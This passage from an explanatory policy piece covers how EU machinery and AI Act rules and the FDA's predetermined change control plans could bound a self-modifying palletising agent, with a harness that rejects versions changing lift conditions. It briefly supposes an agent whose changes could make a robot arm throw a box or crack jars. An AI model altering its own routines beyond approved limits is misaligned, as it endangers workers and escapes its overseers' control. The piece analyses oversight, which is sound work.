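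The gap is real, but it existed before machinery was moved out of the AI Act, because the high-risk requirements for AI in regulated products had not yet begun to apply. The same amendment postponed those requirements from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. If the Commission meets its deadline, machinery will get its rules no later than the products that stayed under the AI Act. The critics have a stronger case about what happens if the Commission misses it, because the AI Act's duties would have started automatically, while the new ones depend on the Commission writing them in time and in full. The forklift driver would gain little from the records the Machinery Regulation currently requires, since those clauses give the driver no right to see them.

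The amendment also redefined "safety component" in the AI Act. Its introductory notes explain that an AI system intended only for purposes such as automation or performance optimisation has no safety function. The picking agent, whose job is to save time and prevent dropped boxes, seems to fit that description. But the definition also covers a component whose failure endangers people or property, which could include an agent that can make the arm throw a box over the fence. Meeting the definition doesn't by itself make a system high-risk, but a manufacturer would have a simpler case if fixed limits made such a throw impossible.

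### Approving future changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, used to require companies to freeze a machine-learning algorithm before selling it and to seek approval again after changing it, according to MIT Technology Review's *The FDA wants to regulate machine learning in health care* (2019). The FDA recognised that this requirement sacrificed some of the technology's benefits, and in 2019 it proposed a new framework.

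Congress wrote the predetermined change control plan into law in December 2022. A company submits the plan to the FDA with its medical device. The plan lists the changes the company intends to make, explains how the company will develop, test and install each one, and assesses their benefits and risks, including their combined effects. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Other significant changes still need a new review.

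A plan of this kind for the palletising agent might contain:

- **Permitted changes:** `LiftSpeed` between 0.3 and 0.7 metres a second, press depth between 2 and 4 millimetres, and any approach path inside the fixed boundary.
- **Excluded changes:** the condition for lifting a box, the value of `FirmGrip`, signals to the PLC, and the safety program.
- **Tests:** 30,000 simulated picks using grip times from the plant's log, with no lift below 0.6 bar, followed by a week on one cell.
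- **If a test fails:** keep the old version and inform the controls engineer.

The harness would reject version 418 before running any tests, because it changes the condition for lifting. It would also reject the 8-millimetre press that cracked the jars. But it would allow the agent to raise `LiftSpeed` to 0.7 metres a second. In the earlier example, that speed was safe only because the deeper press gave a firmer grip. Whoever writes the plan would therefore have to test the permitted settings together, including the fastest lift with the shallowest press.

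Under European law, an integrator could put the same plan in its technical documentation. Changes within the plan would then be "foreseen or planned", so they could not be substantial modifications. The main difference is that the FDA reviews the plan before authorising the device, whereas nobody outside the company has to review a plan for a European picking routine. Without that review, a badly chosen range could go unnoticed until a box fell.

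Such plans work best when people can list the changes in advance, as they often can for retraining a network on new data. They work poorly for an agent that may restructure a whole routine, because a planned change such as "improve `PickBox`" is too vague to assess. A plant that adopted the plan above would lose any improvements outside it, but its controls engineer could learn the permitted ranges once and know the limits of every later version, including those nobody had time to read.
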